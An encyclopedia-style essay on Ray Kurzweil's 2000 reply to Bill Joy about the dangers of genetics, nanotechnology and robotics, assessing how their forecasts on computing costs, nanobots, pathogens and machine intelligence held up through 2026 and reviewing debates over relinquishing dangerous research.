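# Ray Kurzweil's "Promise and Peril": his reply to Bill Joy on dangerous technology, and how its claims have fared

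## Joy's warning and Kurzweil's reply, 1998 to 2001

"Promise and Peril" is a short essay by the American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil about technologies that could one day kill people on a vast scale. He published it in October 2000 as a reply to Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In Wired magazine that April, Joy had urged humanity to give up some research in genetics, robotics and nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms. Kurzweil agreed that the dangers were real, but he wanted work in these fields to continue, with bans on particular dangerous designs, regulation, policing and technical defences.

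Both men were known for building technology. Kurzweil invented a machine in 1976 that read print aloud to blind people, received the National Medal of Technology in 1999, and wrote books predicting that computers would match human intelligence. Joy had worked on the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, cofounded Sun, and helped design microprocessors. People listened to him in large part because of this record. John Markoff (2000), reporting on the essay as it went on sale, called Joy an unlikely prophet who was breaking ranks with a habitually optimistic industry.

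Joy and Kurzweil met in the autumn of 1998 at Telecosm, a technology conference run by the writer George Gilder. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, describes sitting in the hotel bar with John Searle, a philosopher who studies consciousness, when Kurzweil came over and resumed an argument with Searle from an earlier panel. Kurzweil held that technological progress would speed up and that people would become robots or merge with them. Searle answered that this could not happen, because robots could not be conscious. Joy had always thought of such robots as science fiction, and it unsettled him to hear someone he respected call them a near-term possibility. Kurzweil then gave him a partial preprint of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Reading it left Joy sure that Kurzweil was understating the chance of a bad outcome. The passage that troubled him most, on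 how people might drift into dependence on machines, turned out to be a quotation from Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber.

Kurzweil gave his account in a panel discussion published in Partisan Review's *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002). He said critics had complained that his first book said too little about danger, so he wrote at length about dangerous scenarios in the next one. Joy drew partly on those scenarios for the warning that Kurzweil set out to answer in 2000. Kurzweil remembered the Wired article as coming about eight months after their meeting, but by Joy's dates it was closer to a year and a half.

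### How Joy arrived at relinquishment

Joy groups genetics, nanotechnology and robotics under the initials GNR, and his robots include machines at least as intelligent as people. He warns that all three fields could produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered virus or a nanobot (a hypothetical robot of roughly molecular size) could multiply and escape its maker's control. Joy had spent 25 years working on computer networks, where replication can already run out of control, but the worst result there is a disabled machine or network, whereas GNR replicators would do their damage in the physical world.

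Joy thinks GNR technologies would give individuals and small groups a destructive power that had belonged to states. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to need large-scale activity. Joy expects GNR technologies to require only knowledge, without large facilities or rare materials. He calls the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

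Commerce makes this harder to stop. Governments developed the twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction in their own laboratories, mostly for military use, whereas companies develop GNR technologies because they promise cures, longer lives and cheap goods. Joy points out that nobody profits from publicising the dangers, and that no clear line divides commercial uses from military ones. A series of small steps, each sensible by itself, can also add up to great power and great danger.

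Joy has a worst case in mind for each field. In genetics, it is a plague released by an army or a terrorist, or by accident. In nanotechnology, it is "gray goo", runaway nanobots that consume the living world. In robotics, it is either a species of machine that builds improved copies of itself and displaces humanity, or people who move their minds into machines and are no longer recognisably human.

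Joy's evidence for these cases is uneven. Genetic engineering was already an industry in 2000, with about 50 engineered crops approved in the United States. For nanobots, he relied on Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* and a physicist's statement in 1999 that circuits built from single molecules had become practical. A molecular circuit falls far short of a machine that copies itself. Joy linked the two largely through money, as he expected profits from molecular electronics to draw investment into the rest of nanotechnology.

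Joy cites two estimates to show how large the danger might be. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, though Joy gives no time span. Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", and added that people had always accused him of being an optimist. The two estimates are closer than they sound, because Leslie's leaves up to a 70 percent chance of survival, which is also better than even, and Kurzweil's allows for a risk well above 30 percent. Joy shows no calculation behind either, so they are best read as informed guesses. Joy adds that both leave out the many terrible outcomes that fall short of extinction.

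Joy considers leaving Earth, but asks who would be responsible for those left behind and notes that people might take their problems with them. He also considers building technical shields, but judges them at least as dangerous as the things they would stop. "The only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment", he writes, by which he means deliberately not developing a technology, or not pursuing the knowledge behind it, because it is too dangerous. He is encouraged by the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. He wants scientists to adopt an ethical code like the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle on colleagues where necessary. He also wants inspections on an unprecedented scale, and concedes that these would reduce people's privacy and expose some company secrets.

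Joy is much less clear about what to give up. He speaks of "certain kinds of knowledge" and "certain GNR technologies" but never lists the research that should end. He approves of golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, if its developers take proper care. He puts off the hardest question, what to relinquish, by saying that humanity might understand this if it could first agree on what it wanted.

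### The argument of "Promise and Peril"

Kurzweil's reply came out in the magazine Interactive Week on 23 October 2000. He put it on his website, KurzweilAI.net, on 9 April 2001, so many people date it to 2001. A later copy on another of his sites, Kurzweil's *Promise + Peril* (2000), confirms the earlier date. He reused whole paragraphs in a letter to a magazine in early 2001 and in testimony to Congress in 2003.

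*Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) begins by accepting nearly all of Joy's diagnosis. Kurzweil restates the dangers in the order he expects them: designer pathogens from college laboratories, then self-replicating nanotechnology, which he puts at least one decade away and probably more than two, then robots that outthink people and may not stay friendly. He says he helped bring these dangers to Joy's attention and often ends up defending Joy when other commentators call the scenarios impossible.

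Kurzweil thinks those commentators go wrong because they assume progress will continue at today's rate. He calls this the "intuitive linear" view and contrasts it with his "law of accelerating returns", the claim that technological progress speeds up at least exponentially. This claim supports Joy's case as much as his own, because faster progress brings both cures and pathogens sooner. Kurzweil acknowledges this, writing that the technologies that empower individuals also amplify "our destructive impulses" and that a routine biotechnology laboratory will soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb.

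Kurzweil disagrees with Joy about how to respond to these dangers. He makes a moral case for continuing, asking whether we should tell millions of people with cancer that we are cancelling bioengineered treatments because someone might misuse the same techniques. He also argues that any company or nation that stopped would be committing economic suicide. Finally, he suggests that people two centuries ago would have thought it mad to run the risk posed by today's nuclear arsenals, yet few people in 2000 would want to return to the short, poor and disease-ridden lives of that earlier time. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because only people who have survived the risks so far can answer. It shows that earlier risks turned out well, but Joy fears one that nobody would survive.

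Kurzweil then asks at what level relinquishment makes sense. He rejects giving up all technology, Kaczynski's position, as neither desirable nor feasible. He thinks giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology would also fail, because a general trend towards smaller devices leads to nanotechnology and many separate projects are pursuing it. He argues that a ban would drive the work underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people, including terrorists.

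Kurzweil supports "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers give up specific dangerous designs but continue working in the rest of the field. His examples come from nanotechnology, where the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, had proposed that researchers forgo any device able to replicate in a natural environment. Kurzweil adds a ban on replicators that carry their own copying instructions. Under the "broadcast architecture" of the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, replicators would have to fetch those instructions from a secure central server, which could block the request. Kurzweil admits that this architecture is impossible in the biological world as it stands, so it would not protect against biological threats, the danger he expects first.

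In his 2000 reply to Joy, Kurzweil proposed fine-grained relinquishment and other ethical guidelines, oversight by regulators, "immune" responses designed for each technology, and computer-assisted surveillance by the police, but he did not rank these protections. The introduction printed above the essay on his website mentions only ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Summaries of the essay often say that he put defence first. The mistake is understandable, since the one success he describes at any length is antivirus software, from which he takes "a small measure of comfort". He explicitly ranked defence higher only later, in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (Kurzweil, 2003), when he asked Congress to give defensive technologies "a much higher priority".

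Kurzweil describes Joy's prescription as halting technology and the pursuit of knowledge in broad fields such as nanotechnology. This is much broader than anything Joy proposes, though Joy is vague enough to invite that reading. Later in the same essay Kurzweil describes a smaller difference, saying that both men think technology should advance and that if they disagree, it is over the "granularity" of relinquishment. They continued to argue in public, and appeared together in the Hoover Institution's *Future Shock* (2001), a discussion recorded that December.

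### Kurzweil against the sceptics

Besides debating Joy, Kurzweil put considerable effort into arguing with people who rejected Joy's remedy because they did not believe in the dangers. Journalists obscured this by often pairing the two men as pessimist and optimist. The House Committee on Science, in *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), noted that many experts had dismissed Joy's predictions as science fiction. Kurzweil recalled in *Partisan Review* that a Nobel-winning biologist had told him self-replicating nanotechnology run amok was a hundred years off. He replied that this was a fair estimate at the current rate of progress, but that accelerating progress would shorten it to about 25 years.

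Gilder, the host of the 1998 conference, was another sceptic. He and Richard Vigilante attacked Joy's essay in The American Spectator in March 2001. They opposed relinquishment, as Kurzweil did, but they also doubted the dangers, which Kurzweil and Joy both thought were real.

The fullest of these exchanges was with Michael Dertouzos, who directed the Laboratory for Computer Science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Dertouzos had criticised Joy in a column, MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), a few weeks before Kurzweil's essay appeared. He argued mainly that nobody can tell in advance what a technology will do. Engineers built time-shared computers in 1963 to spread the cost of a $2 million processor, and the Pentagon's research agency built the Arpanet to avoid buying more machines, but both succeeded because they let people share information. Dertouzos wrote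 that we cannot agree even in hindsight whether cars have been good for society, yet Joy wanted to pick out harmful technologies beforehand. He added that faster chips are not smarter, and saw nothing in current research that would lead to intelligent machines. He advised waiting for evidence, and stopping when danger was imminent.

*Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* (Kurzweil and Dertouzos, 2001) continued the argument in the magazine's January/February issue. Kurzweil replied that machines were already getting smarter, and described talking with a German speaker through software that translated their speech in real time. He also argued that self-replication doesn't require intelligence, since computer viruses are stupid and still copy themselves perfectly well. He thought unpredictability was beside the point, because people don't need to foresee every use of a technology to see the danger of every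 college biotechnology laboratory being able to make self-replicating pathogens.

Dertouzos answered that the exponential growth of machines does not extend to the people who use them. Chips had improved enormously, but word processors had not helped anyone write better than Socrates or Descartes, and human needs had hardly changed in thousands of years. His own laboratory had systems that understood speech on narrow subjects such as the weather or airline bookings, but he would not call them intelligent. He said nobody knew whether machines would ever become intelligent, and anyone who claimed to know was stating a belief. He accepted every protection on Kurzweil's list but thought them incomplete, because they all relied on reason, which had so often failed to predict where technology would go.

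Dertouzos was the more careful of the two about what anyone could know about machine intelligence in 2001, but he was less convincing about misuse. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* he argues that the ratio of good to evil uses of a technology matches the ratio of good to evil people, which stays roughly constant. Even if that is true, the same small share of malicious people can do far more damage if each person becomes more capable of it, which was Joy's worry from the start. Dertouzos's advice to wait until danger is imminent also depends on getting some warning, and Joy had written that the breakthrough to uncontrolled replication might come suddenly.

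In *Don't Count Society Out*, John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid grant that self-replicating technologies pose a serious problem, but they accuse technological prophets of tunnel vision. They argue that a forecaster who looks only at the technology ignores the society that develops and deploys it, and so overestimates the threats, underestimates the solutions, and sees the future as unavoidable. This objection applies to Kurzweil as well as to Joy. Kurzweil did consider regulators, professional codes and the police, but he also called nanotechnology "inevitable", and his case against giving up whole fields relies heavily on that claim.

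## Forecasts of progress and danger, 2000 to 2026

Kurzweil called nanotechnology inevitable because he thought he had measured how fast technology advances. He recommended replacing the "intuitive linear" view with a "historical exponential" one, in which the pace keeps rising.

Kurzweil's best illustration comes from his 2003 testimony to Congress. He said that in 1985 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, so a plan to finish in 15 years looked absurd. At a constant pace, the work would have taken 10,000 years. If output doubles every year, it takes about 14, and the genome project did finish slightly ahead of schedule.

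Kurzweil explains such cases with the law of accelerating returns. Engineers use each generation of tools to build the next, as when they design better chips on computers. Any single method eventually reaches its limits, but by then people are looking hard for a replacement, and growth continues with the new method. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and counted five such methods, the fifth of which was the integrated circuit. Success also attracts money, which he thought would increase the rate of exponential growth.

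This last step turns exponential growth into double exponential growth. A quantity that grows exponentially doubles at fixed intervals, while in double exponential growth each doubling takes less time than the one before. On a chart with a logarithmic scale, exponential growth is a straight line and double exponential growth curves upwards. Kurzweil's essay claims that growth is at least double exponential however one examines the data. People can test this claim by checking whether doubling times keep getting shorter.

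### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's most striking number is his estimate that the twenty-first century will bring as much progress as 20,000 years at the pace of 2000. He assumes that the rate of "paradigm shifts", or fundamental changes of method, doubles every decade, so that by 2100 it is 1,024 times higher. If every year in a decade counts at the rate reached by the end of that decade, the total is

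10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

A rate that rises smoothly gives a smaller total:

(10 / ln 2) × (1,024 − 1) ≈ 14,800 years.

Kurzweil doesn't show his calculations, but two of his other figures fit the first method. He told Congress that the whole twentieth century had seen only about 20 years of progress at the current rate, which is the sum of 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on. He told the biologist who thought self-replicating nanotechnology was a century off that it would take about 25 years. Ten years at twice the old rate, ten at four times and five at eight times add up to exactly 100 years of progress at the old rate. With smooth growth, the same progress would take 30 years.

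Both totals keep the doubling time fixed at ten years. The famous figure therefore leaves out the double exponential growth that the same essay claims, and half of the progress it counts falls in the 2090s. For the 26 years since 2000, the smooth version predicts about 73 years' worth of progress. People who lived through those years can't judge that claim, because no one knows what a year of progress is.

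Progress has no natural unit. Kurzweil relies on a list of milestones, from the first cells to the World Wide Web, with ever shorter gaps between them. But whoever makes such a list chooses what goes on it, and recent inventions are easier to remember and to split into small steps than ancient ones. The gaps would probably shrink somewhat even if progress had been steady.

The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2005), assessed Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* in *Singularity draft review*. He agreed that computers were improving at an extraordinary rate but saw slow progress elsewhere. Americans were spending more time in their cars than a generation earlier, he wrote, and nothing from recent biotechnology compared with penicillin or the Pill. A single rate of progress for all technology therefore depends on how much weight one gives to computers.

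Quiggin thought faster computers might still speed up everything else, depending on the elasticity of demand for computation, or how strongly use responds to price. If use rises by a larger proportion than the price falls, computing takes up a growing share of the economy and eventually determines its growth rate. If use rises by less, computing becomes almost free and the rest of the economy carries on as before. He also pointed to problems like weather forecasting, where each equal step of improvement requires multiplying the computing power, so exponential progress in computers produces only linear progress in results.

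Kurzweil had answered this sort of objection in 2003 by arguing that official statistics treat a much better product as though it were the old one. He cited two economists who estimated that the quality of existing goods was rising 1.5 percent a year, while the US government's model allowed for 0.5 percent. He had a point, at least about chips. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that until about 2015 the cost of computation fell far faster than the official price index for semiconductors. But a correction of one percentage point a year is tiny compared with a rate of progress that doubles every decade. Kurzweil also told Congress that productivity was "now reaching the steep part of the exponential curve", but in many countries productivity growth slowed from the mid-2000s. Coyle and Hampton wrote their paper partly to find out why.

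Quiggin republished his review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) and remarked that Kurzweil's book had previewed nearly all the claims people were now making about AI. His objection still applies to a single number for all of technology, but not to forecasts about particular technologies, because they have units.

### Computation per dollar

Kurzweil told Congress that computational speed per unit cost was the best measure to track, so it is fair to judge his forecast by that measure. In his 2000 essay, he wrote that under Moore's law, computer power in effect quadruples every 24 months. Gordon Moore had counted only transistors, which doubled in that time. Kurzweil added another factor of two for speed, reasoning that electrons have less distance to travel in a smaller circuit. Over the 26 years to 2026, quadrupling every 24 months multiplies computing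 power by about 67 million, compared with about 8,200 for doubling.

Chip makers lost the extra factor within a few years of the essay. Until about 2004, they could double the number of transistors on a chip without increasing its power consumption. After that, heat kept them from raising clock speeds much further, so they put several processors on each chip instead. Coyle and Hampton matched benchmark scores to prices and found that the cost of computation on general-purpose processors fell roughly 100-fold between 2000 and 2022. It would have fallen about 4 million-fold at Kurzweil's rate, and 2,000-fold even if computation per dollar had doubled only every two years.

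Graphics chips did much better. They perform many simple calculations in parallel, which suits neural networks, and Kurzweil could reasonably count the move to them as one of his changes of method. In May 2000 a computing cluster called KLAT2 set a record low cost of about $1,200, in 2025 dollars, per billion calculations per second. A graphics card on sale in March 2025 offered the same for about 1.2 cents, roughly a 100,000-fold gain. This comparison overstates the gain, since it sets a complete working computer against one component at its theoretical peak. The gain is still about 300 times smaller than Kurzweil's rate would give, though well above what doubling every two years would give.

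To help assess whether doubling times have shortened, the table converts Coyle and Hampton's annual rates into doubling times and adds an estimate for AI chips by the research group Epoch AI.

| Type of chip | Period | Years for computation per dollar to double |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose processors | 2000–2005 | 1.5 |
| General-purpose processors | 2005–2015 | 3.4 |
| General-purpose processors | 2015–2022 | about 21 |
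| Graphics chips | 2006–2015 | 2.1 |
| Graphics chips | 2015–2022 | 3.7 |
| AI chips | 2023–2025 | 1.7 |

The 21-year figure is an average that includes one benchmark on which computation became more expensive. On tests of how much work a processor completes, the doubling time was six or seven years. Other estimates also point to a slowdown after 2000. The research group AI Impacts found that the price of the cheapest computing was taking 10 to 16 years to fall by a factor of ten, compared with about four years over the previous quarter century. Epoch AI studied 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 and estimated a doubling time of about two and a half years.

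The performance per dollar of AI chips has grown faster than that since 2023, by about 49 percent a year, but over a short period. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's range for the doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years, which is too wide to show that growth is faster than it was in 2000.

Kurzweil still has defenders on this point. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that studies covering a decade or two capture only one method levelling off and miss the jump to the next. The objection is sensible, which is why the comparison across 25 years matters. The post also fits a curve to Kurzweil's chart, with a doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023 that keeps shrinking. The curve implied a nearly eightfold gain between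 early 2023 and the end of 2025, but Epoch AI measured a gain of about 2.5-fold for the average AI chip sold. In the comments, a former chip designer pointed out that successive hundredfold gains had taken six years, then nine, then eleven.

Kurzweil was counting on three-dimensional molecular circuits, probably built from carbon nanotubes, to become the dominant computing hardware in the 2010s. That hasn't happened either, and chip makers still use silicon.

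Total AI computing capacity has grown much faster than computation per dollar, mainly because companies are spending more. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, and that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Improvements in computation per dollar account for only about 1.5-fold of either figure. Kurzweil was right that success would draw in more resources. But the cost of training these models has been rising 3.5-fold a year, and spending can't grow faster than the economy indefinitely.

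### Shrinking devices

Kurzweil also told Congress that electronic and mechanical technologies were shrinking by a factor of 5.6 per linear dimension per decade. At that rate, he said, most technology would be nanotechnology by the 2020s.

The names of chip generations make this forecast look better than it was, because nothing on a "3-nanometre" chip is three nanometres across. A more accurate measure is the gate pitch, the distance from one transistor's gate to the next. The pitch was about 260 nanometres on the chips Intel was about to start selling when Kurzweil testified, and is about 48 in the 3-nanometre generation, which entered production in 2022. It shrank 5.4-fold in almost two decades, a reduction Kurzweil expected in roughly one decade. At his rate, it would have fallen to about 10 nanometres. The spacing of the finest wires shrank faster, from about 220 nanometres to 24, but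 still much more slowly than he forecast.

Quiggin noticed in 2005 that the trend could not last, because it would have made transistors smaller than atoms within about 15 years. Most chips do have features under 100 nanometres, but they already did in 2003, as Kurzweil acknowledged. Mechanical devices are a worse problem for the forecast, since cars, pumps and tools have not shrunk to that scale.

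### Nanobots

Nobody had built self-replicating nanotechnology by 2026. That fits Kurzweil's "at least one decade", but a forecast that gives only an earliest date is hard to get wrong. His other statements were bolder. The 25 years he gave the biologist have now roughly passed. In 2003 he also predicted that nanotechnology would let people make almost any product for pennies per pound in the 2020s, and that nanobots in the brain would provide virtual reality by 2030.

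Kurzweil told Congress that there was a consensus that building things molecule by molecule was feasible, but there was no such consensus. Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, had argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that Drexler's molecular assemblers could not work. Because an assembler's "fingers" would themselves be made of atoms, he argued, they would be too fat for enough of them to fit around a chemical reaction and control it, and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held.

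Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His assemblers would bring reactive molecules together in the right positions. He pointed to the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins from instructions. Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water and make only the kinds of material found in living things, which excludes most of what Drexler wanted to build. *Chemical & Engineering News* published their exchange in December 2003, eight months after Kurzweil's testimony.

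Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since molecular machines in cells already build things and copy themselves. But cells don't show that a machine could do the same with hard, dry materials, and Drexler had no experiment showing that one could. The US National Research Council reviewed the question in *A Matter of Size* (2006) and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such manufacturing would achieve.

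By then Drexler had backed away from the "gray goo" disaster that made his ideas famous. In 2004 he told the journal *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term. In a paper that year he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing would not need free-roaming replicators, because fixed machines in a small factory would be more efficient. On their account, someone would have to build a runaway replicator on purpose. This makes the accident that Joy feared less likely, but someone could still build a replicator to do harm.

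The closest thing to a self-copying nanobot is a DNA device about 100 nanometres across, which Feng Zhou and colleagues described in *Toward three-dimensional DNA industrial nanorobots* (2023). It can grip, align and join parts, and it can make copies of itself. The device is an advance, but it is far from a machine that could live off its surroundings. Researchers have to supply the parts and drive each step with heat and ultraviolet light, so it cannot keep copying itself without them.

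### Pathogens from ordinary laboratories

In 2000 Kurzweil expected that routine laboratories would "soon" be able to make devastating pathogens. Three years later he said more sophisticated laboratories already could. He was right about the direction of change. Reading and making DNA became much cheaper, and by 2005 scientists had rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus from its genome, though they were specialists working under strict containment.

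It remains doubtful how far such abilities have spread beyond specialists. Joy expected knowledge alone to be enough, and a chatbot that can explain laboratory methods to anyone is a good test of that idea. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

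This suggests that in 2025 practical skill was still a barrier that explanations could not easily remove. Kurzweil's "soon" has turned out too early for the ordinary college laboratory. The trial offers limited reassurance, though, because a trial of this size can miss a modest effect, AI models have improved a great deal since, and Kurzweil was worried about people who already worked in laboratories.

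### Machine intelligence

Kurzweil's essay puts robots that outthink people last and gives no date for them. In 2003 he expected computers to exceed the human brain's capacity in the 2020s, and machine intelligence to surpass human intelligence well before 2050. These forecasts have held up far better than the ones about nanobots.

The research group METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (2026) reported that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025, and put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. In early 2025, METR had estimated a doubling time of about seven months over the previous six years. This doubling time has shortened, as double exponential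 growth requires, although the tasks are mostly in software and METR has changed some of them.

Epoch AI's capabilities index also shows progress speeding up, from 6 points a year to 14 since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, but on that scale the recent advance is a straight line. The same few years of AI progress can look linear or exponential depending on the unit, and Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 years of progress has the same problem.

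In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991, as OpenAI (2026) reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In 2000 Dertouzos saw nothing in the research of the time that would lead to intelligent machines, and he was wrong about where it could go. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Tabarrok (2026) quotes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, no longer expects anyone to need him to prove a theorem. He thinks the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence transforms human life, has already begun but is "wildly unevenly distributed".

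Quiggin describes something similar but is more doubtful about where this leads. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), posted in late November, he accepts that AI might take over the whole economy if superintelligent agents become real. He finds it slightly more plausible that AI will transform coding, mathematics and a few other fields while many others change little, and says nobody can be sure.

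The three technologies have not arrived in the order that Joy and Kurzweil gave. Capable AI arrived before nanobots, which do not yet exist. The order matters because Kurzweil expected nanotechnology to help create intelligent machines. Nanotube circuits would supply the computing power, and nanobots would scan the brain from inside so that engineers could copy its methods. AI researchers needed neither, and instead trained neural networks on enormous amounts of data using growing numbers of silicon chips. AI may well help to design the first nanobots, if anyone builds them.

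## Giving up dangerous research, 2000 to 2026

Joy wanted people to give up some of these technologies before anyone developed them. Kurzweil would accept a ban on specific dangerous designs, but not on whole fields or all technology.

### The case against broad bans

Kurzweil's first argument is that the benefits and dangers of technology are entangled. He quotes Kaczynski, naming him only after the passage, as he had in the book that unsettled Joy. Kaczynski argues that medicine depends on chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, and on equipment that only a rich, advanced society can supply, so nobody can keep the good parts of technology and throw out the bad. He concluded that people should give up all of it. Kurzweil agrees about the entanglement but thinks the benefits are worth the risks.

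This argument could also undermine Kurzweil's own proposal. If every part of technology depends on every other, nobody can remove a single dangerous design either. His proposal requires that benefits and dangers be inseparable across a field but separable for a particular design. That is often true, but someone has to show it in each case. For example, chemists can refuse to make nerve gas and still make pesticides, even though the first nerve gases came out of pesticide research.

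Kurzweil's other arguments get weaker as a ban gets narrower. Cancelling all bioengineered treatments would badly harm patients, but a ban on building one pathogen might not harm them at all. A company that leaves a profitable market loses ground to its competitors, but it loses little by giving up something nobody would buy. Banning one design would also give fewer trained people a reason to work in secret than banning a whole field would, because most of them would still have plenty of legal work. Deciding whether to ban something is harder when it is both dangerous and valuable.

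The philosopher Max More had attacked Joy five months before Kurzweil's essay appeared. In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he called relinquishment both unworkable and unethical. Six billion people would never all agree to it, he wrote, and they had already failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and fairly easy to detect. If responsible people alone gave up a technology, he argued, they would disarm themselves and leave it to the hateful and the authoritarian. More allowed for voluntary limits on particular designs, but he expected reckless developers to ignore them, so he wanted open societies to speed up their research and develop defences.

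More's moral argument starts with the billions of people who suffer from disease and ageing. He goes further than Kurzweil, saying that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved humanity's chances of survival. His reason is that he values knowledge and progress above mere survival. Few people who share Joy's fears would accept this, since knowledge and progress also end if nobody survives.

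More's nuclear example is less one-sided than he thought. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade, but six decades later only nine had them. Governments slowed the spread without stopping it. Slowing the spread helps a lot if a weapon takes the resources of a state to build, but very little if one small group can build something that kills everyone. More also dismissed genetic engineering as an insignificant danger compared with nanotechnology and AI, yet most of the limits that scientists and governments have tried since concern biology.

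### What the weapons conventions achieved

Joy's evidence that people can give up a dangerous technology comes from weapons. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without waiting for other countries to do the same. Joy explains this as self-interest, because such weapons took enormous effort to create but rogue states and terrorists could then easily copy them. Governments later banned biological weapons in a 1972 convention and chemical weapons in a 1993 convention. Joy hoped that relinquishment would become a habit, and that countries would cut their nuclear arsenals to a worldwide total of 100 weapons.

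The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. It employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug maker. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, the American biologist whose lecture on biological weapons Joy cites, found their explanation plausible for years, until in the 1990s his team traced the deaths to the laboratory.

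The Soviet biological weapons programme, which Joy leaves out of his praise for the Biological Weapons Convention, damages his case. The convention had no inspectors. Whistleblowing worked, as Joy hoped it would, but slowly. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain and described the programme in 1989, 14 years after the convention took effect. When Joy wrote, governments were negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly to protect its companies' secrets, an obstacle Joy had named. The Chemical Weapons Convention does have inspectors, and its members finished destroying their declared stockpiles in 2023, although Syria used sarin after joining.

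The Soviet case also fits Kurzweil's warning that banned work continues underground, though he was thinking of terrorists and here a government did the work. It doesn't support his claim that those who stop ruin themselves. The United States kept its defensive research, and Nixon gave up little of military value because the country still had nuclear weapons.

Companies and governments want genetics, nanotechnology and robotics much more than Nixon wanted biological weapons. Joy also expected that dangerous work in these fields would not need large facilities, which makes the inspections he proposed harder to carry out. The Soviet Union hid a biological weapons program with tens of thousands of workers for years, so a small laboratory should be easy to hide.

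### A rule for nanobots and a genome already published

Kurzweil's model for a workable ban was the Foresight Institute's guideline against replicators that can survive in nature, which was still a draft in June 2000. One way to comply, which Drexler had long recommended, was to make the machines depend on an ingredient that is rare in nature, so that any that escaped would soon stop working. The institute wanted the field to adopt these controls voluntarily and cited the rules American biologists had followed for recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms.

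Those biologists had faced a harder test, because they held back from experiments that they wanted to do and knew how to do. In the 1970s they halted the new work until they could assess its risks, and at the Asilomar conference in 1975 they agreed to resume it under strict guidelines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025). Nanotechnologists promised not to build something that nobody could build, and their guideline has held only because nobody has been able to break it. Even the self-copying DNA device of 2023 complies, since it works only with researchers' help.

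Kurzweil faced a harder case in October 2005, when government and university scientists announced that they had rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people. Its full genome went into GenBank, a public database, because the journal *Science* required this before publishing the work. According to KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be 'un-published'* (2005), he wanted the government to remove the genome and share it only with scientists who had passed a security check, with criminal penalties for anyone who leaked it. He also wanted Congress to keep similar data off government websites.

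Joy agreed with him, and the two former opponents wrote *A recipe for destruction* for the *New York Times* (Kurzweil and Joy, 2005). They compared the genome to the design of an atomic bomb and judged it more dangerous. A bomb maker needs plutonium or enriched uranium, whereas someone with the genome could add the virus's eight genes to an ordinary flu virus. They thought a bomb might kill a million people in a city, while the virus could kill tens of millions. They argued that scientists could still publish useful findings, such as which mutation made the virus so deadly, without releasing the whole genome. They also called for a large programme of defences against viruses.

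Supporters of publication replied that the data would help scientists around the world detect and resist future pandemics. The government's biosecurity advisers had approved the papers, the biologist Phillip Sharp defended the decision in *Science*, and the genome stayed in GenBank.

No one is known to have used the published genome of the 1918 flu virus to cause harm in the 21 years since its release. The worst estimates of the danger were probably too high, because later flu strains descend from the 1918 virus and have left many people partly immune. The research has also been useful. In 2010 scientists showed that the vaccine against the 2009 pandemic flu protected mice from the 1918 virus. But scientists with security clearance could have done that experiment under Kurzweil's scheme, so the result supports reconstructing the virus more than publishing its genome to everyone. A more basic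 problem with his scheme was that it came too late. Joy had written in 2000 that ideas cannot be taken back once they are out, and he and Kurzweil admitted that they were trying to contain information that had already been released.

### Moratoria in biology

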